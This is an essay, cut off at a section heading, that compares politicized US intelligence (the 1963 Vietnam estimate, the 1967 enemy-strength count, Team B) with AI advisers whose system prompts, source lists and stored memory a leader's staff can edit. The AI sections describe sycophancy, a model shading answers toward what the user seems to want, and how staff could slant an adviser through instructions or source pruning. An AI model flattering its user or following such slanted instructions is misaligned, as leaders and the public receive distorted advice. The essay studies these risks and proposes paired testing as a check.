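# Politicized intelligence as a precedent for AI advisers tailored by a leader's staff

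## What politicized intelligence is, and which parts of an AI adviser staff can change

Politicization means shaping intelligence so that its conclusions fit a policy or a leader's wishes rather than the evidence. In *Politicization and Advantage*, Warner (2019) traced the phrase "politicization of intelligence" in English-language books back only to the 1970s, although rulers wanted agreeable news long before that. Most of the literature concerns the United States, where intelligence agencies work for elected leaders who have policies to defend.

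Leaders can now also turn to AI chatbots for advice. In October, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) wrote to President Trump about press reports that he had spent hours consulting Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, during an Oval Office meeting in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would likely celebrate. US forces seized Maduro a few weeks later, though this sequence does not show that the answer influenced the decision.

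Musk's company controls Grok's instructions. A staff-tailored AI adviser is an AI system that advises a leader, whose own staff sets its instructions, sources or manner. Whether staff would repeat the distortions of politicized intelligence depends on how intelligence and AI advice are each produced.

### From raw report to the president's desk

CIA's *The Intelligence Cycle*, an official web page archived in 2004, divides intelligence work into five steps. Officials say what they need to know. Collectors gather material from agents, intercepted signals, satellites, newspapers and broadcasts. Specialists decrypt, translate and sort it. Analysts weigh how reliable each item is, fit the items together and write "finished intelligence." The agency delivers this to readers, whose next questions start the cycle again.

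Raw intelligence differs from finished intelligence in that nobody has yet compared it with the rest of what the government knows, so a raw report carries a description of its source and a warning about how far to trust it. Julia Curlee (2026) warned in *What They Want to Hear* that a raw report becomes ammunition when those caveats are removed. She is a former CIA analyst who briefed a vice president and served on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump.

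Finished intelligence takes several forms. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal judgment that the US intelligence agencies agree on, often after long negotiation. The President's Daily Brief is shorter and goes to very few people. In *First Callers*, a study for the CIA, Treverton (2013) reconstructed how the agency produced the Brief around 1995. The Brief's staff met on the morning before delivery to hear what readers had asked that day. They considered those interests alongside the newest secret reporting and the day's newspapers, then looked for authors around the agency. By eight in the evening, a draft was ready for the head of analysis and the CIA director, who could get it at home by secure fax. Editors kept changing it overnight. The printed copies were ready by 5:30 a.m., and over the next few hours briefers delivered them by hand, answered questions and returned to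 headquarters to report the readers' reactions. William Webster, who directed the CIA from 1987 to 1991, recalled catching up on the editors' overnight changes during the car ride to the White House.

Some of these procedures may be out of date. *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (lamplighter, 2026), a user's post on the Drudge Retort news site, relays a Reuters report of November 3, 2026 that intelligence sharing across the government has slowed. According to a comment on the same page, the CIA is ending joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the body that oversees NIEs.

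Many people along this route can alter the message. A manager can send a draft back, an agency can bargain over wording before it agrees, and an aide can decide which pages the leader sees. Much of this is ordinary editing, which makes the harmful kind hard to spot. In *The Perils of Politicization*, a 2010 handbook chapter, the 28-year CIA veteran Pillar pointed out that moving a sentence within a paper can change what the paper conveys, even if the sentence itself stays the same. He also described managers who demand more proof for a draft the White House will dislike than for one it will welcome.

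### The forms politicization takes

Direct pressure means ordering or asking analysts to change a conclusion, or appointing people who will deliver the wanted one. Curlee's example is from 1967, when General William Westmoreland held down estimates of enemy strength in the Vietnam War over a CIA analyst's objection. With indirect pressure, leaders signal the answer they want without ordering it, through repeated questions, access, promotion or punishment, as the Nixon and Ford administrations did over Soviet nuclear forces in the 1970s. In cherry-picking, officials leave the analysis unchanged but pass on only the parts or raw reports that support a chosen conclusion. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office sent raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels.

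Curlee adds retaliation, which targets the workforce rather than any single paper. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence removed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, who had stood by an unwelcome finding on Venezuela. Curlee writes as a critic of the administration, which says it is restoring objectivity.

Scholars draw these boundaries differently. Joshua Rovner's *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008) treats threats of punishment as part of direct pressure. It classes cherry-picking as neglect, because a leader who picks and chooses does not change the estimate itself. But for someone who reads only the selected parts, cherry-picking differs little from changing the estimate.

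Pillar thought direct pressure was rare and not very effective, because it is so plainly improper that analysts can easily resist it. In his account, most politicization requires only that analysts know what leaders want, which they can learn from the news. He compared a judgment to a lever that slides by degrees. Analysts estimate how large an army is or how likely an attack is, usually on thin evidence, so a slight push can change the answer. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from murky intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. One of the agency's historians later called the question an "analytic coin toss." The analysts concluded that there had been an attack, as the Johnson administration wanted, but later research suggests that they were wrong.

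Pressure to politicize intelligence can also come from below. Warner described a dispute from 1965 to 1970 in which CIA economists wrongly insisted that Cambodia would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. A later CIA history found that some of those involved had not wanted to give the military an excuse to widen the war. A leader's staff, just like analysts, may shape advice to serve their own policy rather than the leader's.

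Pillar doubted that anyone could prove more than a few cases of politicization, since nobody can show what an agency would have said in a different political climate. To work around this problem, Rovner looked first for documents that showed pressure. Where he had none, he relied on indirect signs and counted a case only if several independent people had complained, analysts had suddenly dropped their usual methods, and the finished paper hid doubts or disagreements.

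Leaders can fool themselves as well as the public. Pillar described a policymaker who keeps asking about one topic, receives many reports on it, and concludes that there must be something there, forgetting that his own questions prompted the reports.

### Why leaders press for a matching answer

Rovner started by asking why a president would risk a scandal by pressuring analysts to change an estimate. No law obliges presidents to heed estimates, so they can ignore the ones they dislike.

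Rovner's answer, which he called the oversell model, lies in domestic politics. The model requires both a leader's public commitment to a disputed policy and a "critical constituency," meaning a domestic group able to damage the policy or the leader's political future. A leader in that position needs to show that the whole national security establishment agrees. Intelligence agencies are especially useful for this because outsiders cannot check claims that rest on secrets. But honest estimates include caveats that weaken the case for the policy, so the leader presses the agencies to drop them. Rovner expected direct pressure where commitment and opposition were both strong, and indirect pressure where they were weaker.

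Rovner's cleanest comparison comes from the Johnson administration. In 1964, intelligence estimates undercut the case for fighting in Vietnam, and the White House paid them little attention. In 1967, when the president was committed to the war and opposition was growing in Congress and on the streets, the White House pressed the CIA to accept a lower count of the enemy. Rovner also tested rival explanations and found them less satisfying. These included the ideas that pressure grows when intelligence chiefs are personally close to the president or when agencies depend on the White House for protection.

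However, pressure occurred in five of his six cases, so they show more about what such episodes have in common than about how often committed leaders hold back. The thesis also explains why leaders apply pressure, but it explains less about the quiet drift Pillar described, which can happen without any pressure.

In a 2011 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), Rovner wrote that politicization makes intelligence estimates more certain than the evidence allows. Agencies then grow reluctant to revisit bold statements, even when new information contradicts them. Policymakers and intelligence agencies also distrust each other for years afterward.

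### How close should analysts sit?

If leaders distort analysis, one remedy is to keep analysts away from them. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who led the office that wrote the national estimates from 1952 to 1967, argued for this in a 1949 book. After the Second World War, the State Department had taken over his research unit and scattered it among the bureaus that made policy, and Kent had resigned. Davis reported in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, an early-1990s article in the CIA's journal, that Kent thought good management could fix most problems of working under policy officials, but not the skewing of analysis to suit a boss's wishes and fears.

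Kent was less strict about separating intelligence from policy than his reputation suggests. He conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close, since analysts who do not know what a leader is trying to do cannot help him. As a compromise, he proposed keeping intelligence and policy organizations separate but in constant contact. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed Kent's book, thought even this was too timid. He wanted analysts to tell elected leaders which parts of a situation the United States could influence.

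Robert Gates moved the CIA in Kendall's direction when he ran its analysis from 1982 to 1986. He argued that analysts had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers" or their work would be neither relevant nor timely. Davis was then teaching experienced CIA analysts, who regularly cited Kent to resist Gates. At Gates's confirmation as CIA director, critics charged that he had helped slant intelligence on the Soviet Union. Soon afterward, he told the agency's staff in a speech, *Guarding Against Politicization* (Gates, 1992), that even the perception of a tainted search for truth was deeply troubling. According to *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015), the speech asked managers to build a culture of openness and dissent and urged analysts to challenge their managers.

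Rovner argued that if domestic pressure is strong enough, leaders will manipulate estimates however the government arranges its offices. Keeping analysts at a distance from leaders may still protect against Kent's worry that analysts would slowly absorb a leader's outlook.

Richard Betts, a political scientist who has written on intelligence since the 1970s, warned that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization simply because they disagree, according to Curlee. Warner quotes him calling it "a fighting word." The accusation has since become partisan. In August 2025, Betts wrote in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that both American parties were accusing each other of corrupting intelligence, and he doubted that either would accept the other's evidence. In his judgment, abuses on the Trump side far outweighed lapses by intelligence officers.

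### Tailoring and distortion

Part of an adviser's job is to fit advice to its reader. The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013) observed that a secretary of state needs different intelligence support from the commandant of the Marine Corps. The President's Daily Brief exists because an aide to President Kennedy asked in 1961 for one digest small enough for a breast pocket. Treverton recorded how later presidents received it. George H.W. Bush read it with a CIA briefer at his side. Bill Clinton for a time read it alone later in the day. In George W. Bush's second term, his chief of staff arranged "deep dives," long conversations with the analyst who knew a subject best.

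Choosing the questions, length and style is tailoring, but changing the conclusion to suit the reader is distortion. Betts similarly approved of packaging that engages a policymaker's concerns, but held that policy preferences must never determine the judgment. One way to test for distortion is to compare the advice that two leaders with opposite policies would receive on the same question from the same evidence. The length, order and examples could differ, but the judgment and the confidence in it should be the same.

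Tailoring and distortion can be hard to tell apart in practice. In the 1980s, as Pillar recounted, the Reagan administration wanted to say that Moscow was behind international terrorism. Analysts negotiated an estimate that stopped short of that claim but included enough about Soviet aid to revolutionary movements that officials could cite it as support. Each sentence in the estimate may have been defensible. The choice of questions can also distort, if every question is meant to find support for the same policy. So even when an edit to an AI adviser looks like tailoring, someone still needs to check how it changes the answers.

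### The parts of an AI adviser

An AI adviser that runs on a large language model has several parts, and different people control them. The trained model is a very large set of numbers that a company has adjusted, over months of computation, until the model produces useful text. An office that buys access can switch models or sometimes pay for extra training, but its staff cannot directly edit a belief in the model.

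The other parts are easier to change because they are mostly plain text or settings. A system prompt is standing written instructions that the model receives before the user's question. A persona is a role that those instructions assign the model, such as a cautious lawyer or a hawkish strategist. A source list sets which documents or sites the system may search and which it must exclude or rank low. Stored memory consists of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to new ones.

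When a minister types "Are our sanctions working?", the software adds other text to the question before the model starts to answer. It puts the system prompt, which includes the persona, in front of the question and adds any stored notes that seem relevant, such as a note that the minister announced the sanctions in March. It then searches the permitted documents, ranks the results and copies the top passages into the same block of text. After that, the model produces the answer a fragment at a time, and everything in the block affects which fragment is likely to come next.

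The system draws an answer *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *s*, *m*, *d*, *q*), where *s* is the system prompt, *m* the stored memory, *d* the retrieved passages and *q* the question. The retrieved passages depend on the question and the source list. The company fixes *p* when it trains the model. Staff can change the system prompt, the source list and often the stored memory. The minister asks the question and sees the answer.

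| Part | Who can usually edit it | What the leader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The company that built it | A product name, perhaps a version number |
| System prompt | The company, and whoever administers the system for the office | Usually nothing |
| Persona | Whoever writes the system prompt | The tone of the answer, not the instruction behind it |
| Source list | Whoever administers the system | Links to some documents used, but not those left out |
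| Stored memory | The software, the user and sometimes an administrator | In some products, a page of notes |

Some companies add rules of their own that a customer's instructions cannot override, and some let users read the instructions. Where staff do have control, they can use the same text box to tailor answers or to distort them. "Answer in 150 words and put the conclusion first" is tailoring, while "Treat the sanctions as effective" is distortion. "You are a hawkish strategist" could be either, depending on whether the minister asked for a hawk's best case or believes he has a neutral adviser. Removing a skeptical research institute from the source list is cherry-picking, even though every citation in the resulting answer may be accurate.

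An adviser can also lean toward the wanted answer without being told to. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want instead of the one the evidence supports, and common training methods encourage it. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and in the standard version the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). The developer then adjusts the main model toward answers that score highly. If people favor answers that agree with them, even slightly and without noticing, those answers score higher and the main model learns to agree more often. Developers test for sycophancy and train against it, but have only partly succeeded.

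Pillar's analysts needed no order to shade their work toward what the leader hoped to hear, only a sense of what that was. One stored note about the minister's March announcement can give a model the same cue. The analysts responded to it because they feared for their access and careers, whereas a model does so because of its training.

One claim that needs testing is that staff-tailored advisers would distort advice faster. Slanting an intelligence estimate has usually meant influencing many people, any of whom could object, through rounds of drafting and review. An aide can rewrite an AI adviser's system prompt in minutes, and the change affects every later answer on the subjects it covers.

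The other claim is that the distortion would be harder to see. No analyst is in the room to look uncomfortable, no footnote records a dissent, and the leader may not know that the instructions exist. But software can leave better evidence than a spoken hint. House Judiciary Democrats maintain that federal law requires the White House to preserve the prompts a president and his staff submit to chatbots in official work. If that requirement covers system prompts, the exact wording of an edit would survive. An AI system also allows the comparison that Pillar thought impossible with people. In a paired test, an examiner gives the system the same question and evidence with and without a given change, then compares the answers. Someone other than the staff who made the change needs access to both versions to run the test.

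## Vietnam: the 1963 estimate and the 1967 count of enemy forces

Two of the best-documented cases of politicization come from the Vietnam War. In 1963, the CIA's director sent back a pessimistic National Intelligence Estimate and received an optimistic one in its place. In 1967, officers and analysts argued for months over the size of the enemy in South Vietnam and reached agreement mainly by leaving some groups out of the count.

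### The estimate that McCone sent back

In early 1963, about 10,000 American military advisers were helping South Vietnam fight the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. The Kennedy administration thought the war was going well enough to plan the advisers' withdrawal. Analysts in Sherman Kent's Office of National Estimates thought South Vietnam's position was getting worse. In *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, Harold Ford uses CIA files to reconstruct what happened to their draft estimate. Ford was a senior member of Kent's staff at the time, so he writes partly as a witness for the side that lost the dispute over the draft.

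The draft of NIE 53-63 forecast a struggle that would be "protracted and costly" at best, partly because of weak leadership and poor morale in the South Vietnamese army. The State Department was the only reviewing agency that found it too pessimistic. On February 27, in front of a packed room, CIA director John McCone rebuked Kent for contradicting "the people who know Vietnam best" and told him to get their views.

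Nearly all of those people were making or carrying out the policy. General Paul Harkins, the US commander in Vietnam, wanted the estimate to acknowledge "steady and notable progress." General Earle Wheeler, the Army's chief of staff, wanted the sentence about weak leadership heavily qualified because the American advisers were very sensitive on the subject. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, objected to a passage on South Vietnamese soldiers abusing villagers. He said that Radio Hanoi made the same charges and that the CIA should not repeat them.

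Kent's staff defended the draft. George Carver, a staff member, reported that nearly every mid-ranking officer interviewed by military intelligence on his return from Vietnam had described the abuses, although such officers seldom mentioned them in official correspondence. The board above the staff gave in anyway. The final version, dated April 17, began: "We believe that Communist progress has been blunted and that the situation is improving." McCone later told President Kennedy that the estimate had indicated "we could win." Three weeks after the estimate was published, antigovernment riots broke out in Hue, and in November South Vietnam's president was overthrown in a coup and killed.

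McCone had some reason to distrust Kent's office, which had wrongly judged in 1962 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. Asking analysts to check their work against experience in the field is also a normal part of a director's job. But McCone had asked officials to judge their own programs. He came to see this himself, apologized to Kent and promised not to do it again.

### Sam Adams and the captured documents

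American infantry began arriving in large numbers in March 1965. The US military headquarters in Saigon, under General William Westmoreland, kept the official count of enemy forces, known as the order of battle. By mid-1967 his staff was predicting a "crossover" point at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them, a prediction that depended on how many men the enemy had.

The count covered several groups. Main and local forces were full-time soldiers, some from the Viet Cong and some from the North Vietnamese army. Administrative service troops supplied them. Guerrillas operated in squads and platoons, often near their own villages. Self-defense militia guarded villages under Viet Cong control, and secret self-defense units gathered information in areas the government held or contested. Political cadre ran the Viet Cong's administration. Analysts often grouped guerrillas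 and militia as "irregulars."

Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, started studying Viet Cong manpower in 1966, when American troops were capturing enemy documents in bulk. He later set out his evidence in a CIA memorandum for the record, *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967). According to Adams, no US agency had researched the number of irregulars between early 1962, when the US military command put them at 100,000, and September 1966. That month, he wrote a working paper arguing from captured documents that the command should at least double its figure. He then wrote a study that estimated 250,000 to 300,000 irregulars and had 83 footnotes, most of them to captured documents. The CIA never published the study. The stated reason was that the command was about to publish its own.

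Other evidence also suggested that the official count was too low. In January 1967, an informal CIA study used documents and population statistics to estimate that there were 304,000 irregulars. Shortly afterward, a captured document surfaced in which the Viet Cong appeared to claim 330,000. An unpublished study by Westmoreland's own command arrived at 198,000, still far above the official figure.

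The official figure for irregulars stayed at 112,760 for more than a year and a half. But according to CIA extracts from 1967, the command raised its count of regular soldiers (main and local forces) from 85,000 in January 1966 to more than 115,000 in mid-May 1967.

Ford found that many CIA colleagues agreed with Adams's general argument, although Adams later portrayed himself as a lone voice. George Allen, a veteran analyst, called the 1962 figure for irregulars, which his own team had produced, a "guesstimate." Carver, by then the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, took Adams's conclusions to the White House. In May 1967, the CIA told the State Department that the enemy's total strength was probably around 500,000 and might be higher. Kent's old office agreed that the command was undercounting enemy forces but did not accept Adams's highest total of 600,000.

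### A ceiling of 300,000

Richard Helms, CIA director since 1966, predicted in January 1967 that "the Vietnam numbers game" would grow more heated and more political. He wanted a Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 14.3-67, to settle the size of enemy forces with a figure every agency could accept. When the drafters deadlocked, he called the agencies together in June and told them they had to agree.

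The command's representatives had little freedom to agree to anything. In July, Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran its order-of-battle section, told Allen that he shared the CIA's estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000 because it was "a command position." On August 20, Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, wrote in a cable that including the two self-defense groups would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, whereas the command had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. He warned that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase, after months in which the command had projected "an image of success." Abrams wanted the estimate to omit both groups.

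In September, Carver led a delegation to Saigon that included Adams and analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency. They found large gaps in the command's evidence, but its officers refused to change their position. On September 10, Carver cabled Helms that he could only conclude that Westmoreland had given an instruction "tantamount to direct order" to keep the total under 300,000. He wrote that the reason seemed to be that a higher figure would bring unacceptable criticism from the press.

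Carver was inferring an order he had not seen. Abrams's cable and what Hawkins told Allen both support the inference. Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, Westmoreland's intelligence chief until mid-1967, later testified that the ceiling was artificial and politically motivated.

The day after the cable, Carver met Robert Komer, a close aide of President Johnson who ran the pacification program in Saigon. Komer spoke for an hour about the need to protect the image of progress. He insisted that the estimate omit a number for the irregulars, because it would push the total above 400,000, which was politically unacceptable. According to Allen, Komer also told Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point."

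By September 13, Carver had worked out a compromise with Westmoreland, and all the agencies accepted it the next day. They agreed on figures for soldiers, service troops, guerrillas and political cadre, but gave no number for the militia. Adams protested angrily, and Allen, who was in Washington, thought about resigning.

Participants disagreed about whether Helms had ordered the retreat. Adams and Komer said he had, and Adams remembered a cable that left the delegation no choice. Carver denied receiving any orders, and in 1992 Helms did not recall sending such a cable. The CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975) states that no such cable existed, but Carver had vetted that statement, so it is not independent of his account.

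Helms may not have needed to give Carver an order. He recalled that Carver already knew his view that it "didn't mean a damn" what figures they agreed on so long as they agreed. Helms was also fighting the military and the White House over the CIA's finding that bombing North Vietnam was not seriously hampering the enemy's war effort, and his biographer Thomas Powers thought he did not want a second fight. Westmoreland's ceiling put direct pressure on his own officers, while Carver was under at least indirect pressure from Helms.

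### How the total fell

The CIA's 1975 statement includes a table of the figures at each stage. The August column shows the figures from the draft that the Washington agencies took into the dispute.

| Category | Washington draft, August 1967 | Military command | Saigon agreement, September | Published estimate, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces | 121,000 | 119,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
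| Administrative service troops | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| **Military force (subtotal)** | **221,000–281,000** | **213,000** | **224,000–249,000** | **223,000–248,000** |
| Political cadre | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Militia and similar groups | 120,000 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
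| **Sum of all figures given** | **431,000–491,000** | **298,000** | **299,000–334,000** | **298,000–333,000** |

The August draft put the enemy's organization at 431,000 to 491,000 people. The published estimate gave a total only for the military force, 223,000 to 248,000, which was 208,000 lower at the low end and 243,000 lower at the high end. Leaving out the militia removed 120,000 from each end of the range, and setting aside the cadre removed another 90,000. The minimum for the military force rose by 2,000, while cuts to the maximum figures for soldiers, service troops and guerrillas lowered the high end by a further 33,000.

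Restoring the August draft's 120,000 militia would raise the published military total to between 343,000 and 368,000. Adding the cadre as well would bring it to between 418,000 and 453,000, close to the number Komer had called unacceptable. Changing the definition of "enemy forces" was enough to produce the smaller total, without falsifying any captured document or field report.

The CIA argued in 1975 that it had not accepted the military's numbers, since the command had raised its own figure for the military force and the final figures were within the August ranges. The final figures for the military force as a whole and for the guerrillas were within those ranges, but the figure for service troops was 35,000 to 40,000, and its August range had started at 40,000. The low end of the final sum was also exactly 298,000, the command's original total.

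### What readers of the estimate saw

SNIE 14.3-67 came out on November 13, 1967, fourteen months after Adams's first working paper. In its opening conclusions, CIA (1967) estimated 118,000 regular soldiers and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, and judged that enemy strength had declined over the past year. Ford added the two figures for a maximum of 208,000 and compared it with the 285,000 to 305,000 in an NIE from July 1966. This comparison overstates the drop because the sum leaves out the service troops and the two estimates used different categories. Readers in 1967 could not make a fair comparison either, because the drafters had decided not to recalculate earlier strength under the new definitions, citing incomplete and unreliable data.

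The qualifications came much later in the text. The CIA's drafters wrote that they could not confidently estimate the current size of the militia, although some documents suggested about 150,000 in early 1966. They also acknowledged that the whole communist organization was "of course considerably greater" than the military force. An earlier estimate, *SNIE 14.3 1 67*, had told readers to expect new figures on the self-defense forces in this one. Ford doubted that caveats so deep in the text could influence readers as much as the hard numbers at the front.

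Adams filed his objections four days before the estimate was published. He argued that the militia numbers were no less certain than others in the estimate, and that the command itself had recently drafted figures of about 100,000 for the self-defense forces and 20,000 for the secret ones. These add up to the 120,000 in the Washington draft.

Adams also challenged the published estimate of 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas. Documents from early 1966 gave 170,000 to 180,000, which the CIA's drafters dismissed as "almost certainly exaggerated." If there had been 170,000 then, the published estimate implied a fall of 47 to 59 percent. But South Vietnamese statistics showed that the population under Viet Cong control had fallen by only 31 percent over roughly the same period. Adams thought the Viet Cong were trying hard to rebuild their guerrilla units, so he doubted such a steep decline and wanted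 the maximum raised to at least 120,000. He conceded that some Viet Cong officials might have inflated their returns, so his calculation casts doubt on the published estimate but does not prove his higher figure.

Officials used the estimate, which described a shrinking enemy force, in a White House publicity campaign. The command announced over CIA objections that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. A senior CIA officer who saw a draft of the announcement called it "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village." On November 21, Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy was "certainly losing."

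The day after the estimate went out, Helms told President Johnson that he had considered not publishing it. Abbot Smith, who had succeeded Kent, told Adams that his office had no choice once Helms accepted the military's figure.

### The case for leaving the militia out

The command had a serious argument against counting self-defense units together with North Vietnamese infantry. The units included people of all ages, many of them women. They were mostly unarmed, had only partial training, usually served part-time and did not leave their home areas. A combined total would be of little use to a field commander trying to judge the force he might meet in battle. The CIA's drafters accepted this in the published estimate and warned that a single total would be misleading.

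The two sides also counted in different ways. To enter the order of battle, a unit had to meet strict tests, such as captured prisoners or a certain number of captured documents from its headquarters. This made the order of battle conservative and slow to change. CIA analysts were making an estimate, so they could use judgment to fill known gaps, which usually produced a higher figure. R. Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analysis in 1967, thought it would have been dishonest to insist on the higher number when the evidence was "spongy."

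But the militia also built bunkers, warned of approaching troops and inflicted casualties. The drafters admitted that some of the enemy's military losses came from groups outside the military total. The command could count a militiaman as an enemy loss when he died, even though it had not counted him as an enemy soldier while he was alive. This made the losses look larger in proportion to the force, so any calculation of a crossover point was unreliable.

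The argument about comparability also does not justify giving no figure for the militia, because the August draft had already dealt with that problem by listing them on a separate line. Abrams and Komer objected to the size of the resulting total and to how the press would treat it.

### What the Tet Offensive did and did not show

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked across South Vietnam. The offensive was much larger than officials had led the public to expect, and it shocked Americans who had heard for months that the enemy was fading. In February, the CIA and the military's own analysts sent the secretary of defense a joint paper on enemy manpower that used the CIA's high estimates. In May, Westmoreland was still resisting including the militia in the count.

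However, the attacks did not establish how large the enemy's forces were, because they revealed little about how many village militia existed. The enemy suffered a military defeat, and Carver argued that its failure to follow up the offensive showed the Saigon figures had been about right. But heavy losses could also explain that failure, and the enemy might have run short of regular troops and guerrillas whether it had 50,000 militia or 150,000.

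A better count might not have prevented the surprise either, because officials had also misjudged the enemy's plans. In December, the CIA's Saigon station warned that the enemy was planning coordinated attacks throughout the country, but Carver sent the paper to the White House with a note that it did not represent the agency's considered view.

### The trial and the surviving record

In May 1968, Adams complained to the CIA's inspector general that the agency had lacked courage over the count. The inspector general and a board of senior officials rejected his charges, and he resigned in 1973. In 1982, he helped CBS make a documentary, *The Uncounted Enemy*, which accused the command of deliberately understating enemy strength. Westmoreland sued CBS and Adams for libel. The trial opened in late 1984, but Westmoreland dropped the suit in 1985, before the jury reached a verdict.

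The historian Edwin Moïse, who wrote a book on the dispute, thinks the documentary was largely right about the distortion. Several intelligence officers said on camera that pressure from superiors had led them to compile estimates they did not believe. Moïse thinks the program was wrong to suggest that the command had kept President Johnson uninformed, and Ford's evidence supports him. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, warned Johnson that the press would seize on the earlier undercount, and the US ambassador in Saigon cabled the White House that a leak would be damaging. The low figure was mainly for the public, which fits Rovner's account of why leaders press for agreeable estimates.

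James Wirtz, a political scientist, argued in a 1991 article that the quarrel arose because the organizations defined an enemy combatant differently. He also suggested that Tet showed the command had counted too many combat troops, an idea that Moïse calls "preposterous." Wirtz's argument fits the figures in that most of the gap did come from definitions. But Moïse better explains why the command defended its definition so stubbornly, since Abrams had spelled out the political reason before the Saigon meeting began.

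Much of this evidence emerged because the participants had argued in writing. In March 1968, four months after the estimate, *The New York Times* published an article on the dispute that drew on leaked documents. The government declassified the estimate in December 1975. The libel trial brought out sworn testimony and many of the 1967 cables, including Carver's reports from Saigon. The State Department later used Helms's and Carver's CIA files in its official documentary history of the war.

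## Team B: choosing the analysts who reviewed Soviet strategy in 1976

In 1976, the government gave a second group of analysts the secret evidence on whether the Soviet Union wanted nuclear superiority over the United States. It chose them because they already thought the official answer understated Soviet ambitions. In the Vietnam disputes, officials had instead pressed analysts to change what they had written.

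### Why the board wanted a rival estimate

Every year, the intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on the Soviet forces that could attack the United States with nuclear weapons. The historian Giordana Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, traces complaints about these estimates back to the mid-1960s. One early quarrel was over whether the SS-9, a large Soviet missile, could carry several warheads that each hit a separate target. In 1969, President Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that it could or soon would, which strengthened the case for an American missile defense system. Richard Helms's analysts at the CIA disagreed, though they softened their position and printed other agencies' dissents in footnotes. William Colby, who became CIA director in 1973, abolished the Office of National Estimates. He gave its work to individual officers and told them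 to keep in close touch with the White House staff.

These changes did not satisfy the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of scientists, business leaders and former officials. At a meeting with President Ford on August 8, board member John Foster read out a passage that called a Soviet first strike unlikely, and called the passage misleading, according to the White House (1975) record. The board's chairman, George Anderson, handed Ford a letter proposing a "competitive analysis." That morning, Henry Kissinger had told Ford that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit," according to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

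The original plan was more balanced than the one that went ahead. According to the CIA's *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals*, a group of intelligence officers and outsiders would have written an independent estimate on two subjects. A working group would then have compared Soviet and American forces. The CIA's *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process* adds that an independent body would have criticized the result.

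Colby, backed by the heads of all the intelligence agencies, asked the board to examine the estimate in progress before deciding anything. The agencies were concerned about Soviet forces. In December 1975, the CIA's *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s* warned the board that, short of an all-out attack, Soviet programs posed "real and more proximate dangers." The board still found the estimate weak and repeated its request in April 1976.

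By then, George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby. Ford was also fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination. Reagan charged that the administration had let the country slip behind the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its documentary history. Pulcini thinks this challenge led Ford to give in to the board. George Carver, who had negotiated the Saigon compromise in 1967, drafted a letter of ground rules for the board to sign. Bush wrote "Let her fly!! OK." on Carver's note asking permission to send the draft.

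### Ten men and a one-sided question

The experiment used three outside panels, together called Team B, while the agencies' own drafters became Team A. One panel studied Soviet air defense, another studied missile accuracy, and the third studied Soviet objectives. The third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, became famous, and the name Team B usually refers to it. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing the panelists, and Bush's representatives monitored the exercise.

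Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the panel's members were "deliberately selected" from experts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The ten members, counting five advisers, included Paul Nitze, a veteran defense official; Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency; and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had pressed the government to change the estimates while he ran the Defense Intelligence Agency.

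Team B's instructions also favored finding a greater Soviet threat. The analysts were to decide whether "a good case could be made" that the estimates understated Soviet ambitions, and so the Soviet threat, and if so, to explain why the estimates had gone wrong. Nobody asked them whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more modest. A capable advocate can often make a good case for either side of a doubtful question, so answering yes would not show which case was better.

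Appointing people who will reach the desired conclusion is a form of direct pressure, and Rovner counts the Ford administration's handling of Team B as politicization. But the panelists could write what they believed and still produce the report the board expected, so nobody had to ask them to write anything else.

To its credit, Team B included a sentence in its report explaining how its members had been chosen. In 2025, the National Institute for Public Policy published excerpts from the report, with an admiring introduction, as *Intelligence Report of Team B*. The excerpts replace that sentence with an ellipsis and resume with the panel's assurance that it tried to look at the evidence objectively.

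### How the panel read Soviet intentions

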